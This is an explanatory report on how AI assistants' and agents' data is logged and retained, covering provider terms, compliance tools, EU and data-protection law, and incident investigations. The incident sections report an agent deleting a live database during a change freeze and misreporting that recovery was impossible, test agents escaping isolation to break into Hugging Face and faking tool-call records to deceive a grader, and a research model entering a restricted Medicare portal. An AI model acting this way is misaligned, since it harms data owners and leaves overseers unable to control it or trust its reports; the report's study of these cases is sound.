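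OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, keeps two kinds of data from firms that use its models through an API, according to its documentation of 6 November 2026. Abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. Application state is the data a feature needs to store in order to work, and for OpenAI's agents service it lasts until the customer deletes it. If the van firm's developers had built the assistant on that service and never deleted this data, OpenAI could still have B's diagnosis long after the monitoring log had expired.

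Anthropic's terms for API customers are less clear, because two of its documents differ. *How long do you store my organization's data?* commits the company to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions. The 10 November 2026 version of *API and data retention* states that, by default, the company does not retain conversation content, except for its most capable models. A firm that has to tell B where the data is should ask Anthropic which statement applies to its account.

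Chat products keep conversations for longer because users want to return to them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer plans, the company removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, a period that Anthropic (2025) introduced with new consumer terms. If automated systems flag a chat for breaking the rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. In 2025, OpenAI also removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days.

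According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, kept records in two places. The audit log showed who had used Copilot, when, and which files it had drawn on, normally for 180 days. The text of prompts and answers was in the user's mailbox, where the employer's own retention rules applied. In the same year, Google kept chats in its consumer Gemini app for 18 months by default. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. For its Gemini API, Google stored prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect abuse. Both companies may have changed these terms since.

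| Service and date of terms | Usual period | Who can read the content | What can extend the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, November 2026 | 30 days for monitoring logs, until deletion for agents | OpenAI | Law, protection of its services or other people |
| ChatGPT for consumers, 2025 | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | The user, OpenAI | Law, security |
| Anthropic API, undated | Up to 30 days | Anthropic | Law, flagged content (up to 2 years) |
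| Anthropic consumer plans, undated | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | The user, Anthropic | Training (up to 5 years), flagged content (up to 2 years) |
| Anthropic agents on office computers, November 2026 | 6 years | The employer's compliance staff | A longer period set by the employer |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | 180 days for the audit log, the employer's choice for text | The employer's investigators | The employer's licence and settings |
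| Google Gemini app, 2025 | 18 months | The user, Google, some human reviewers | Human review (up to 3 years) |
| Google Gemini API, 2025 | 55 days | Google | Law |

The six-year period in the fifth row means an employer that buys an office agent may end up with a much longer record of its staff and customers than it would have chosen.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is a contract term that bars a provider from storing a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. These exceptions affect agents more than question-and-answer tools because agents need to store unfinished work.

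OpenAI must approve each customer for zero retention. Even then, its agents and conversations services may still store application state. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for a person to review. If an agent sends data to another company's tool, that company's terms apply.

After written notice, OpenAI can also replace zero retention with one of two other arrangements for a particular customer and model. Under "Private Retention", it stores encrypted logs that its staff do not read unless a law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which it may impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep flagged content and have staff read it.

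Anthropic likewise excludes its Managed Agents service from its zero-retention agreements and keeps the service's transcripts until the customer deletes them. It stores batch jobs for 29 days and code execution data for up to 30. Zero-retention customers can still use these features, so a developer at the van firm could switch on code execution, which the agreement doesn't cover, without seeing an error message. A warning is possible, since Anthropic already returns an error when customers under its US health-data arrangement request most of the features that arrangement excludes.

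The most capable models have stricter terms. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models it places in the same class. Anthropic explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags the content, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

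OpenAI gave a similar reason for a different solution. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed automated safety checks across several interactions that would be compatible with zero retention. Customers who want this have to provide storage that they control. The design leaves less data with OpenAI but gives the customer more technical work.

The van firm hardly needs the most capable model to summarise a lease account, so it could choose one that is still available with zero retention. The provider would then keep no copy, so if the firm's own harness had failed to record entry 3, nobody could find out which customer the assistant had looked up.

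### Agent sessions that administrators cannot retrieve

A compliance interface lets an employer's software download some of the records a provider holds, so that administrators can read them. Anthropic's interface, the Compliance API, at first covered chats but not the agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork (which does general office work). Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that the company was adding both agents. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* (version of 13 November 2026) shows that some sessions are still missing.

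| How the agent runs | Can administrators retrieve the transcript? |
|---|---|
| Cowork on the user's computer | Yes |
| Cowork in the cloud, started on the web or a phone | Yes |
| Claude Code on the user's computer, with a company login | Yes |
| Claude Code with a developer's API key | No |
| Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | No |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | No |
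| Any session on the user's computer under zero retention | No |

The same employee could use Claude Code in three of these ways in one afternoon, and an investigator would find only part of the work. If the investigator looks up a missing session by its ID, the system returns the same error whether the session never existed, has expired, belongs to another organisation or took place under zero retention. The investigator therefore cannot tell from the error whether the session took place.

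The transcripts contain prompts, answers, tool calls and the text of tool results, but omit the model's thinking and the employer's standing instructions. Anthropic warns that nothing masks personal data or passwords in the transcripts. If the van firm's assistant had run in Cowork, an investigator could read about B's cancer treatment in entry 3 but probably couldn't find out why the assistant had picked B in entry 2.

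If a user stops the assistant before it finishes an answer, the transcript also omits that answer, including the part the user had already seen. The user may have stopped it because of something in the missing text. The record covers only what passed between the user's computer and Anthropic, not anything else that happened on the computer.

Session records may also fail to identify the person behind work that an agent starts without a user at the keyboard. When someone mentions Claude in a Slack channel, the agent may own the resulting session, and the field for the person who started it can be empty. Each run of a scheduled task is a separate session, and no field contains the task's name, so an investigator may be unable to trace an e-mail sent during a run back to whoever set up the schedule.

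Anthropic lets employers shorten the six-year period to a minimum of 30 days. If an employee deletes a conversation in the Word, Excel or Outlook add-in, it stays in the compliance record until the period ends. Someone who deletes a message about his son's illness could reasonably believe that it is gone.

Anthropic also offers two less detailed records. Owners of an organisation can download an audit log for the past 180 days, which according to Anthropic contains the identifiers of chats but not their titles or text. The activity feed covers six years and also leaves out prompts and answers. It starts when the employer first enables the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, a Chinese version of its questions and answers, confirms that earlier activity is never added, so a firm that first enables the feed after a complaint will not find the earlier activity that prompted it.

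According to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*, the company's compliance interface captures transcripts of meetings recorded in ChatGPT, but its recordings section leaves out older meetings that a firm has imported. A buyer should ask any provider for a list of such exclusions before signing, then run a harmless task in each version of the product and check whether it appears in the log.

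### Turning content on in OpenTelemetry

An employer can also have an assistant send records straight to its own monitoring system. OpenTelemetry's common format leaves prompts and outputs out unless someone switches them on, and Anthropic follows this in Claude Code. The administrator sets three variables separately:

| Setting | What it adds to the trace |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of the user's prompts |
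| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | The inputs of tool calls, such as commands and file paths |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | The content that many tools handle or return |

Suppose the van firm's assistant had the same three settings. With only the second switched on, the trace would contain B's account number but not the note about cancer treatment. An investigator who also had the original request could see that the assistant had looked up the wrong account. The third setting would add B's whole record but would help little in finding that error. Most firms would do better to start with tool inputs than to switch on everything.

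The third setting can miss evidence needed to investigate failures, because Claude Code records a tool's output only if the call returns successfully. If a tool changes half a file and then reports an error, the trace has no output from it. Claude Code also cuts values off at 60 kilobytes by default.

Approvals are better covered here than in the transcripts. Anthropic records how long each tool call waited for a permission decision, which would have helped to interpret the 43 seconds between the van firm's draft and its approval. Anthropic also describes an event that records whether the answer was "accept" or "reject" and its source, such as a configuration file, a one-off choice by the user or a permanent one. A reader of the log can therefore tell fresh decisions from standing rules.

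Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* (version of 21 November 2026) describes similar records for Cowork. They show whether the user approved or rejected each action or whether an existing permission allowed it. Current versions send only metadata by default, but some older versions include prompts and answers unless the administrator turns this off. Whatever the setting, the data includes users' e-mail addresses, folder paths and error messages, which sometimes repeat part of the request that caused the error. A folder name such as "Disciplinary hearing, J. Smith" would reveal sensitive information even without any prompt text.

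The assistant sends none of this data until an administrator enters the address of a monitoring system. After that, the employer holds the data and has to set its own retention period. An employer that uses both the transcripts and OpenTelemetry may have two copies of B's record with different deletion dates.

### The tracing gap in the Model Context Protocol

Many assistants reach e-mail, databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A July 2026 release let companies centrally control which agents may connect to which systems, using the software that manages staff logins. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (30 September 2026), Duraphe welcomes this change but argues that the protocol still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging.

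A record that the assistant had permission to connect is only a small part of the evidence. The van firm's assistant was allowed to use the customer database, so the access control would have worked as intended on the afternoon the assistant looked up B. An investigator also has to match the assistant's request to the database's own record of the same call. Without a shared identifier, the investigator can match them only by time, which becomes unreliable when several assistants query the database within the same second.

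When tracing is on, Claude Code attaches a shared trace ID to the requests it sends to MCP tools over the web. The ID helps only if the tool's operator stores it, and Claude Code omits it by default when a firm sends its traffic through its own intermediary. Until the standard settles the matter, a firm can require its tool suppliers by contract to store the ID.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems, which are those used for certain sensitive purposes or built into certain regulated products. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, from April 2026, gives examples such as assessing credit applications, filtering CVs and pricing insurance. The requirement applies to the whole system, not the general-purpose model inside it.

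Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

Help Net Security adds that the Act requires no specific fields, which is true for most systems. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. For an office agent, the deployer has to work out which fields serve the three purposes. The Act does not explicitly require deployers to log the draft an approver saw.

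Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both articles let other laws, particularly data protection law, set a different period. If the deployer of a high-risk system shortens the retention period for Anthropic's monitoring log from six years to the 30-day minimum, it therefore needs to keep another log for at least six months.

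The article warns developers that their agent is probably high-risk, which seems too broad. The van firm's assistant would probably fall outside these duties, because sending account summaries is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. That would change if the firm let the assistant decide which customers were creditworthy enough for a lease. It could also change if the firm used AI to evaluate staff from their approval times, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

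A log that someone could have altered unnoticed can still have value as evidence, because an investigator can compare it with the customer's copy of an e-mail or the mail server's records. The article, written by the developer of a log-signing tool, goes too far in claiming that such a log has none. The Act does not require tamper-proof logs.

When the article appeared, the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

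Two draft technical standards are meant to fill in the details. The European prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the international ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers AI system logging. Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that neither was finished. A supplier that claims to meet either should be able to name the version.

### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any log containing personal data, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. The UK, where the van firm might well be, kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

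Article 5 of the GDPR contains the main principles, including data minimisation, purpose limitation and storage limitation. Storage limitation forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than its purpose requires. The regulation sets no number of days, so the firm has to choose a period it can defend. Accepting a product's six-year default without considering it would be hard to defend. Article 5 also requires the firm to show that it follows the principles, which is a reason to keep some records.

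Article 17 lets people ask a firm to erase their data, for example when the firm no longer needs it. The firm may still keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. After A's call, it could keep the evidence that it sent B's figures to A, because B might sue, but this would not justify keeping the rest of B's record. Article 9 gives health data extra protection. If the note about cancer treatment does not help to settle what happened, the firm should erase it.

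B can also use Article 15 to ask for a copy of the data the firm holds about B. The firm would then have to find B's data in its traces, including traces of tasks started by other customers' requests. This is difficult if the log can't be searched by person, but an index of every customer who appears in every trace would be another sensitive record.

### Whether a fingerprint is still personal data

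Some designs replace personal data with fingerprints (hashes) or destroy the key to encrypted text. EU regulators have generally treated a fingerprint as a pseudonym. In Opinion 05/2014, the Article 29 Working Party, then the group of EU data protection authorities, concluded that hashed data is not anonymous, because it is open to the guessing attack described earlier.

France's regulator, the CNIL, concluded in its 2018 guidance on blockchains that destroying the key comes close to the effect of erasure but is not strictly erasure, because the encrypted data still exists. In draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, treated encrypted personal data as personal data and warned that encryption can weaken over time.

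In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. It depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. An outside witness that holds only the log's latest fingerprint probably has no such means, but the van firm does because it has the customer list.

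Destroying a key is therefore a good safeguard, but the firm should not promise B that it amounts to legal erasure. Storing a fingerprint on a public blockchain is the riskiest choice, because the firm can't remove it if a regulator later decides it is personal data.

### How long a log has to last

To choose a retention period, the firm needs to know how long mistakes take to come to light. Suppose the delay is 20 days on average and follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones become steadily rarer. The share of errors that surface after t days is

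P(T > t) = e^(−t/20)

With a 30-day window, about 22 per cent of errors (e^(−1.5)) would surface after the firm had deleted the log. With a 180-day window, the share is roughly one error in 8,000 (e^(−9)).

Under an exponential distribution, an error that has gone unnoticed for 30 days still takes another 20 on average to surface, just like a new one. This rarely holds in an office, where an error that nobody has noticed for a month may be the kind that people seldom notice. A wrong balance sent to A prompts a phone call, whereas a wrong address in B's record may do no visible harm until the firm next writes to B.

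The third column below shows a mixture of the two kinds. Nine in ten errors take 10 days on average, and the rest take 110. The overall average is still 20 days, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20.

| Retention window | Surface too late, one kind of error | Surface too late, two kinds of error | Size of the stored log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22% | 12% | 1 |
| 90 days | 1.1% | 4.4% | 3 |
| 180 days | 0.01% | 1.9% | 6 |
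| 365 days | almost none | 0.4% | 12 |

With two kinds of error, the 30-day window misses fewer errors than before, but the six-month window misses about 160 times as many as before. The average delay is therefore a poor basis for choosing a period. The firm needs to know about its slowest errors, and real errors can take far longer than an average suggests.

The last column shows the loss of privacy. If the firm handles the same number of requests every day, a 180-day log holds six times as much personal data as a 30-day log at any moment. In the first model, extending the window from 30 to 90 days preserves the evidence for another 21 errors in 100, and extending it to 180 days preserves it for only one more.

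These numbers are invented, but a firm could replace them with its own by recording the date of the action behind each complaint and the date someone reported it. This doesn't require keeping any prompts. The firm could also delete the content after 90 days and keep a small record of IDs, comparison facts and keyed fingerprints for a year or more, so that it could at least identify which run a late complaint is about.

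### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can override a company's stated retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they had copied its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. A federal court in New York later combined the case with similar ones from other publishers and authors. The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had given their articles to users. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

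On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Judge Wang also denied a ChatGPT user's request to join the case to defend his privacy.

The order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero data retention. When people deleted a chat that summer, it disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI kept a copy in separate storage. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had no stored text to preserve for the zero-retention customers.

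The two sides then agreed to end the general duty. Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025, which released OpenAI from preserving new logs from 26 September onwards. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

By then the dispute had moved to which logs the publishers could read. They had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations related to the publishers' work, arguing that nearly all the others were irrelevant to the case. On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and on 2 December she refused to reconsider.

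She reasoned that users were protected because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a court order restricted who could see it and what they could do with it. Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, which left OpenAI obliged to hand over the 20 million conversations while the copyright claims were still undecided. OpenAI has gone back to its normal deletion periods for new data, but its API terms of November 2026 still allow longer retention when the law requires it.

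De-identification is as unreliable for chats as for the free text in agents' logs. The sample could also include people who never used ChatGPT, if someone else had pasted in a letter about them. Those people could not have deleted the conversation, and most would not know it existed.

### How a lawsuit stops deletion

In the United States, a party that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for failing to keep electronic records. The instruction to stop deleting is called a legal hold. It overrides the automatic deletion schedule and, as in OpenAI's case, can override a user's request to delete data. Providers allow for this in their terms. Anthropic, for instance, lists legal holds as an exception to its zero-retention arrangement.

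A legal hold covers only data that still exists when it begins. If the van firm's provider had deleted the prompts in the first month, a hold in a lawsuit in the third month could not have preserved them. This is a strong argument for collecting less data, because a firm has no control over lawsuits between its provider and somebody else. For example, the publishers suing OpenAI had no dispute with the people whose deleted chats it was preserving.

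Once the van firm expects a claim, it must not destroy the key to B's data on the scheduled date, because that would look like destroying evidence even if the firm had planned the deletion months earlier. After A's call, it should suspend deletion for the run that produced the e-mail and for the next day's attempt to recall it. Other customers' records can expire as usual. The firm therefore needs a log that lets it preserve individual runs, and it must ask its provider and its monitoring company to preserve their copies too.

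## What incident investigations found in the logs

A legal hold can preserve a run only if somebody logged it and noticed the mistake in time. Some investigators of the incidents described here had less evidence than the van firm's six log entries provided, while others had far more than they could read.

### The Replit agent's explanation

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted a live database. According to Dhaka Stream, the deletion affected data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

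Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware reports that when he asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze, it said it had and listed what it had done. In screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and claimed to have "panicked".

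This apparent confession is weak evidence of the cause, because Lemkin's question already contained the accusation and the model generated its answer after the event. "Panicked" also doesn't identify a fault that an engineer could repair. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful explanation in a post reproduced by LatestLY. An agent working in development, where programmers try out changes, had deleted data from the production database, which the live application uses. In response, Replit began automatically separating development and production databases.

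The agent was also wrong about recovery. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Both accounts contradict the agent. If Lemkin had relied on its answer, he might have given up on recoverable data.

According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback reverts the agent's conversation context as well as database changes. A user who restores the data before saving the conversation may therefore lose part of the evidence.

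The public evidence, largely Lemkin's screenshots and the two men's posts, is enough to establish that the agent deleted the data and that Replit's product had allowed it to, but not why the agent issued the command. A log of tool calls would have shown the exact command, the database it was sent to and the permission the agent used, regardless of what the agent claimed later. Audit logs can also have gaps. In 2025 a security researcher reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without its audit log showing that it had used the file.

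### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not yet know which model was behind them.

The company later published a fuller timeline, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of this evidence came from the agents' own logs, some of which Hugging Face's staff retrieved while stopping the intrusion, from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. The staff matched these logs with records from their own platform and decoded most of the commands that the agents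 had encrypted. Without the outside logs, they would have had to infer much more from the effects on their own systems.

Hugging Face used language models to read the log, and estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models run by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the log's stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

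Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, and some operational records of search queries. It could not have limited its warning to the people affected without a record of what the agents had read.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. They were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble before the intrusion.

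| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in the test were exchanging messages through an internal software store and using it to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator control of the store | Took the store offline and preserved its data, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity connected with the same test | Investigated and stopped the test |
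| 20 July | Hugging Face passwords or tokens among files the agents had saved | Contacted Hugging Face |

The first alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Monitoring had worked at least partly, but OpenAI admits that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

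OpenAI learned of its role partly by chance, through details that connected its part of the evidence to Hugging Face's. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI's agents had obtained, and was told that Hugging Face had already done so. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, according to OpenAI's report.

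Identifying individual agents was harder. Many of OpenAI's test runs had used the same credentials for the software store, so a login there was poor evidence of which agent had acted. The van firm would have the same problem if all its staff used the assistant through one account.

OpenAI now plans to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a clearer rule than staff seem to have had on 27 June. The report includes their advice from that day, but not who made the final decision or what information that person had.

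### What the outside investigators could read

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found during six days at OpenAI.

They received a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, with the agents' reasoning and tool calls. About 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

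This huge record still had gaps. The transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. By tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, they also estimated that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped recent entries.

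Some log entries were false. The agents believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make cheating look like legitimate work. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls the agents had faked. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the software logged them.

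OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that no attempt OpenAI observed to manipulate the agents' tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That claim is hard to reconcile with faked tool calls in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different logs or different attempts. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not address the difference.

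Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents sometimes made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third summarised a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to trust the agents for much of the analysis.

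### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test answers, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked. Many of the agents already thought their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for an answer key and wanted to make it look as if they had succeeded.

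Both explanations fit the same downloads and commands, so a log of actions alone could not show which was correct. The reasoning text helped, and it is better evidence than the Replit agent's confession because the models generated it while they worked rather than in reply to an accusation. But it is still generated text, and another model had selected many of the passages the investigators read.

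OpenAI's test results support part of this account. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The test therefore contributed to the failure by giving very persistent agents work they perhaps could not do.

Blaming a single component makes little sense here. The agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. But people at OpenAI had designed the isolation, chosen the test and let it continue after the first alert. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law. Nobody could answer that from the agents' transcripts, because the answer depends partly on what people at the company knew and intended.

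The outside investigators could not answer it either, because OpenAI had limited them to seven questions about the models and their behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repair plans were out of scope, so the public account of what its staff decided, and when, comes largely from OpenAI. The on-call staff could easily end up in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, since theirs is the only recorded advice to let the test continue.

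### The terms of access

At first, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which they already had. The new material led them to revise their report substantially. An investigator who receives only the runs in which something obviously went wrong may miss how the problem began.

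OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the removals did not affect their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text.

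According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed a broader investigation that could take weeks or months. Independent researchers would have examined whether particular training had caused such behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used, and give investigators these records and access to the system on request. Wijk and colleagues could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved.

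OpenAI could share so much partly because the transcripts came from tests. It reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data. The van firm could not give three outsiders a thousand unredacted transcripts without exposing B and many other people.

### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister said this happened on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on e-mails tabled on 23 November, reports that it was already 19 June in Australia at the time.

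OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August. It e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, and nobody there saw the message until the next day. OpenAI took up to 55 days from 18 June to discover the access and about 29 more to report it, 84 in all.

The table shows how much longer an access log for the portal would have been kept under different retention windows. The windows are examples, not the agency's actual policy.

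| Retention window | On 12 August | On 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Deleted 25 days earlier | Deleted 54 days earlier |
| 90 days | 35 days left | 6 days left |
| 180 days | 125 days left | 96 days left |

If the agency had kept its logs for 30 days, it would have lost its own evidence before OpenAI documented the access. With 90-day retention, it would have had less than a week to read the e-mail, understand it and stop the deletion. The delay in reporting mattered as much as the delay in discovery, because a warning on 12 August would have left the agency 35 days.

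A longer window would not have been enough by itself. An Australian inquiry heard on 6 October that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then, OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had informed more than 100 organisations. It admitted that its initial responses had fallen short.

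OpenAI reports no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. That is reassuring only if OpenAI's logs are complete, which the portal's own log, if it survives, could help check. Together, the logs could show which pages the model requested and what the portal returned. They would not explain why OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell the agency. For that, investigators would need to read the company's e-mails and interview its staff.

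The case is a good reason for AI developers to keep logs of their own tests for longer than a month, but a much weaker reason to keep customers' conversations that long, because the access came from a research model.

### Crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Carmakers and courts have dealt with shared control between people and software for longer than most offices have. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

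Within minutes of the crash, the Tesla sent a package of crash data, including video, to the company's servers, after which the car's own copy was no longer readily available. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it could not find the package. The plaintiffs' expert examined the car's computer and found traces of the upload, and Tesla eventually turned out to have the data. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence, but the company denied doing so deliberately.

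The van firm's customers could face a similar problem if the only complete log were on the firm's or its provider's servers. An outside witness could at least prove that such a log had existed.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

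The jury had to decide those percentages itself because no log could contain them. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that this made him responsible. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Crash data can show the position of a pedal and what the cameras captured, but a jury has to decide how much responsibility the designer bears for a driver's inattention.

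### A record of who was in control

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can do the driving in certain conditions, mainly on motorways. It requires a data storage system for automated driving that records a short list of events. These include:

- the driver switching the system on or off, or overriding it with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator
- the system asking the driver to take over, and the reason
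- emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason where relevant, the date and time, and the software version. The regulation does not require this log to include video, continuous speed data or the car's route. A separate event data recorder records speed and braking in the seconds around a crash.

A record this small can show whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment, whether the system asked the driver to take over, and how long before a collision it did so. This protects both the driver and the manufacturer if one wrongly blames the other.

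Investigators cannot determine from the log alone whether the driver noticed the request, whether the driver had enough time to understand the traffic, or whether the system had missed a pedestrian. They need other evidence, such as the event data recorder, witnesses or video.

German law also requires the log to record the car's position at each change of control. The entries must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

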